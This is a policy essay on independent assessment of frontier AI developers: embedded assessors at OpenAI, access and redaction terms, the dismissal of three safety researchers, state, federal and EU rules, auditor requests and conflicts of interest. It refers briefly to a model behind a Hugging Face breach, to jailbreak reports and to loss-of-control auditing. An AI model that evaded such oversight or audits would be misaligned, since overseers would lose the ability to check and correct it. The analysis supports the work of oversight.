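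- Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it is a weaker check on the company than the other three.

All four assignments concern alignment or the safeguards OpenAI uses during training and internal use. None tests whether a member of the public could get the released model to help with a weapon, so evidence on that still has to come from red teams, bounties and government testers. Better monitoring might also help prevent misuse.

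OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure environment on its premises, a process for resolving disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures, and cooling-off periods, which normally stop people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety arguments. OpenAI approves each embedded person and decides on every request for further access. It pays for computing and supplies devices and workspace, but it doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

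If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings, so managers can't keep an embarrassing result from the directors who oversee them, though the directors can still ignore it.

The public will learn less than the board committee, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found during this pilot that an internal model behaved like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach, it could tell the committee but couldn't publish the result. It can still publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected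 its conclusions.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that it declined.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other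 employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

The critics are right about the promise, but the pilots still improve on sending questions to a finished model, particularly because the assessors can publicly describe their restrictions. Access to staff would be the most valuable addition. Assessors can request a document only if they know it exists, and employees are much more likely to mention it in an unplanned conversation than in an interview that management arranged.

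### The dismissals of October 2026

Conversations of this kind are central to a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

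The three deny dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs didn't allow. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of those communications, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni reported being told that OpenAI had lost trust in Balesni for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says that an OpenAI computer error left an executive's email accessible, and describes opening it by accident and reporting this to the company within minutes.

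In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) note that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a pledge to work with outside evaluators. They say OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. They help AI whistleblowers for a living, so they aren't neutral, but they are right that OpenAI had published no evidence for its accusation.

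Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it. A company can ask someone to work with an assessor and also have rules about which files to share and through which channel. If the rules are vague, the person sending a message may see it as cooperation while the security department sees it as a leak. Outsiders can't tell which it was without seeing the messages and the rules that applied at the time.

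Whatever happened, a safety researcher at OpenAI now has a reason to say less to an assessor. The three wrote that they feared a chilling effect on open disagreement about safety. A company could reduce this effect by giving each contact person written permission that names the assessor, the subjects and the channel. If the contact person is unsure what they may share, someone outside their line of management should answer quickly and keep a record of the answer. The assessor should also have a right to know when the company removes a contact person, and to ask that person why.

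California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or the problem. It doesn't cover reports to private assessors such as METR, so staff who talk to one depend mainly on the company's permission.

### What is required and what is voluntary

The pledge that OpenAI's president signed was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced on December 3 for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The table compares the Accord with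 the main state and European rules.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31, 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
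| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Broadly similar publication duties, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a recognised way to meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act | Signatories assess severe risks and use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions |

None of them requires a developer to run a misuse bounty. The EU code mentions bug bounties as one way to watch for problems after release, but signatories can choose other methods.

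Under the Accord, companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so an auditor who starts in December may have to check a company against rules the company wrote for itself. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of meeting the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

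SB 53 requires a developer to say whether and how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk, but does not require it to hire any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, so an assessor's finding could become important evidence if a company's public account were badly wrong. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

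The European arrangement goes further and requires signatories to get an outside evaluation unless the new model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or they search properly and find no qualified evaluator. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the AI Act's duties another way, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

State rules may not last in their current form. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would have overridden much of state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record by pointing out that it had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

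### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor of misuse safeguards needs more than a well-written safety report. A reasonable first request would include:

- every version of the relevant threshold, with dates, to see whether it moved after a test result came in
- complete logs of the capability tests, including abandoned runs, and access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse
- proof that the model and safeguards under test match the ones customers receive
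- all jailbreak reports from the past year, including rejected and duplicate ones, with the dates of repair and retesting
- alerts from the monitoring system, and what staff did about them
- the safety advisers' recommendations, any dissent, and the leaders' decisions
- a list of employees who worked on the tests, so that the auditor can choose whom to interview

The auditor should choose the samples. If 5% of the records in a large set contain a serious error, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the company picks the 60 records, the auditor can learn very little about the rest, even if all 60 are perfect.

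Outside reviewers should also ask the company for a document that shouldn't exist, such as approval for a release it says it blocked. A company can easily prepare paperwork for an inspection, but it has a much harder time rehearsing answers to unexpected questions about a particular week the previous spring.

### Why an audit may still fall short

Few people know enough to do this work, and many of those who do have worked for the companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving Anthropic to join METR because competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety. Someone with that background knows where to look, but may also have former colleagues at the company they assess, and perhaps shares in it.

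Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the main attempt to deal with such conflicts, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce plans to use in its report. The standard covers whether evaluators work for the company while they assess it, but not whether they left a job there last month or hope to start one next month. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment.

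Scientific journals handle conflicts of interest better. Bak-Coleman cites *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. An AI standard could easily copy that rule and exclude assessors who are negotiating for a job with the company. Banning all former employees would go too far while there are so few assessors.

The AEF-1 standard also doesn't expressly bar one developer from controlling an organisation that assesses another. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now has access to OpenAI's training. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

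An assessor can depend on a company without being paid by it. Transluce refuses payment but needs OpenAI's computers, its permission to enter the building, and its agreement to the fuller assessment the two plan for early 2027. Harsh findings could make OpenAI less willing to invite it back. A shared fund that chose and paid the assessors would weaken this pressure, though the company would still control access unless a law took that power away.

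Even a perfectly independent assessor can lack good methods for checking a company's work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing for loss of control, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify and nobody has settled how to measure the risk. Misuse is somewhat easier to audit. An auditor can check the claim that "no tester found a universal jailbreak in 500 hours", but can't check that "the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk" until the company says what would count as insufficient.

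Confidentiality limits what everyone else learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers still had to trust its judgement. Secrecy is easier to justify for misuse, where the redacted material might explain how to defeat a safeguard. The best remedy then is to show the same unredacted evidence to another qualified team, such as a government institute, and publish whether the two teams agree.
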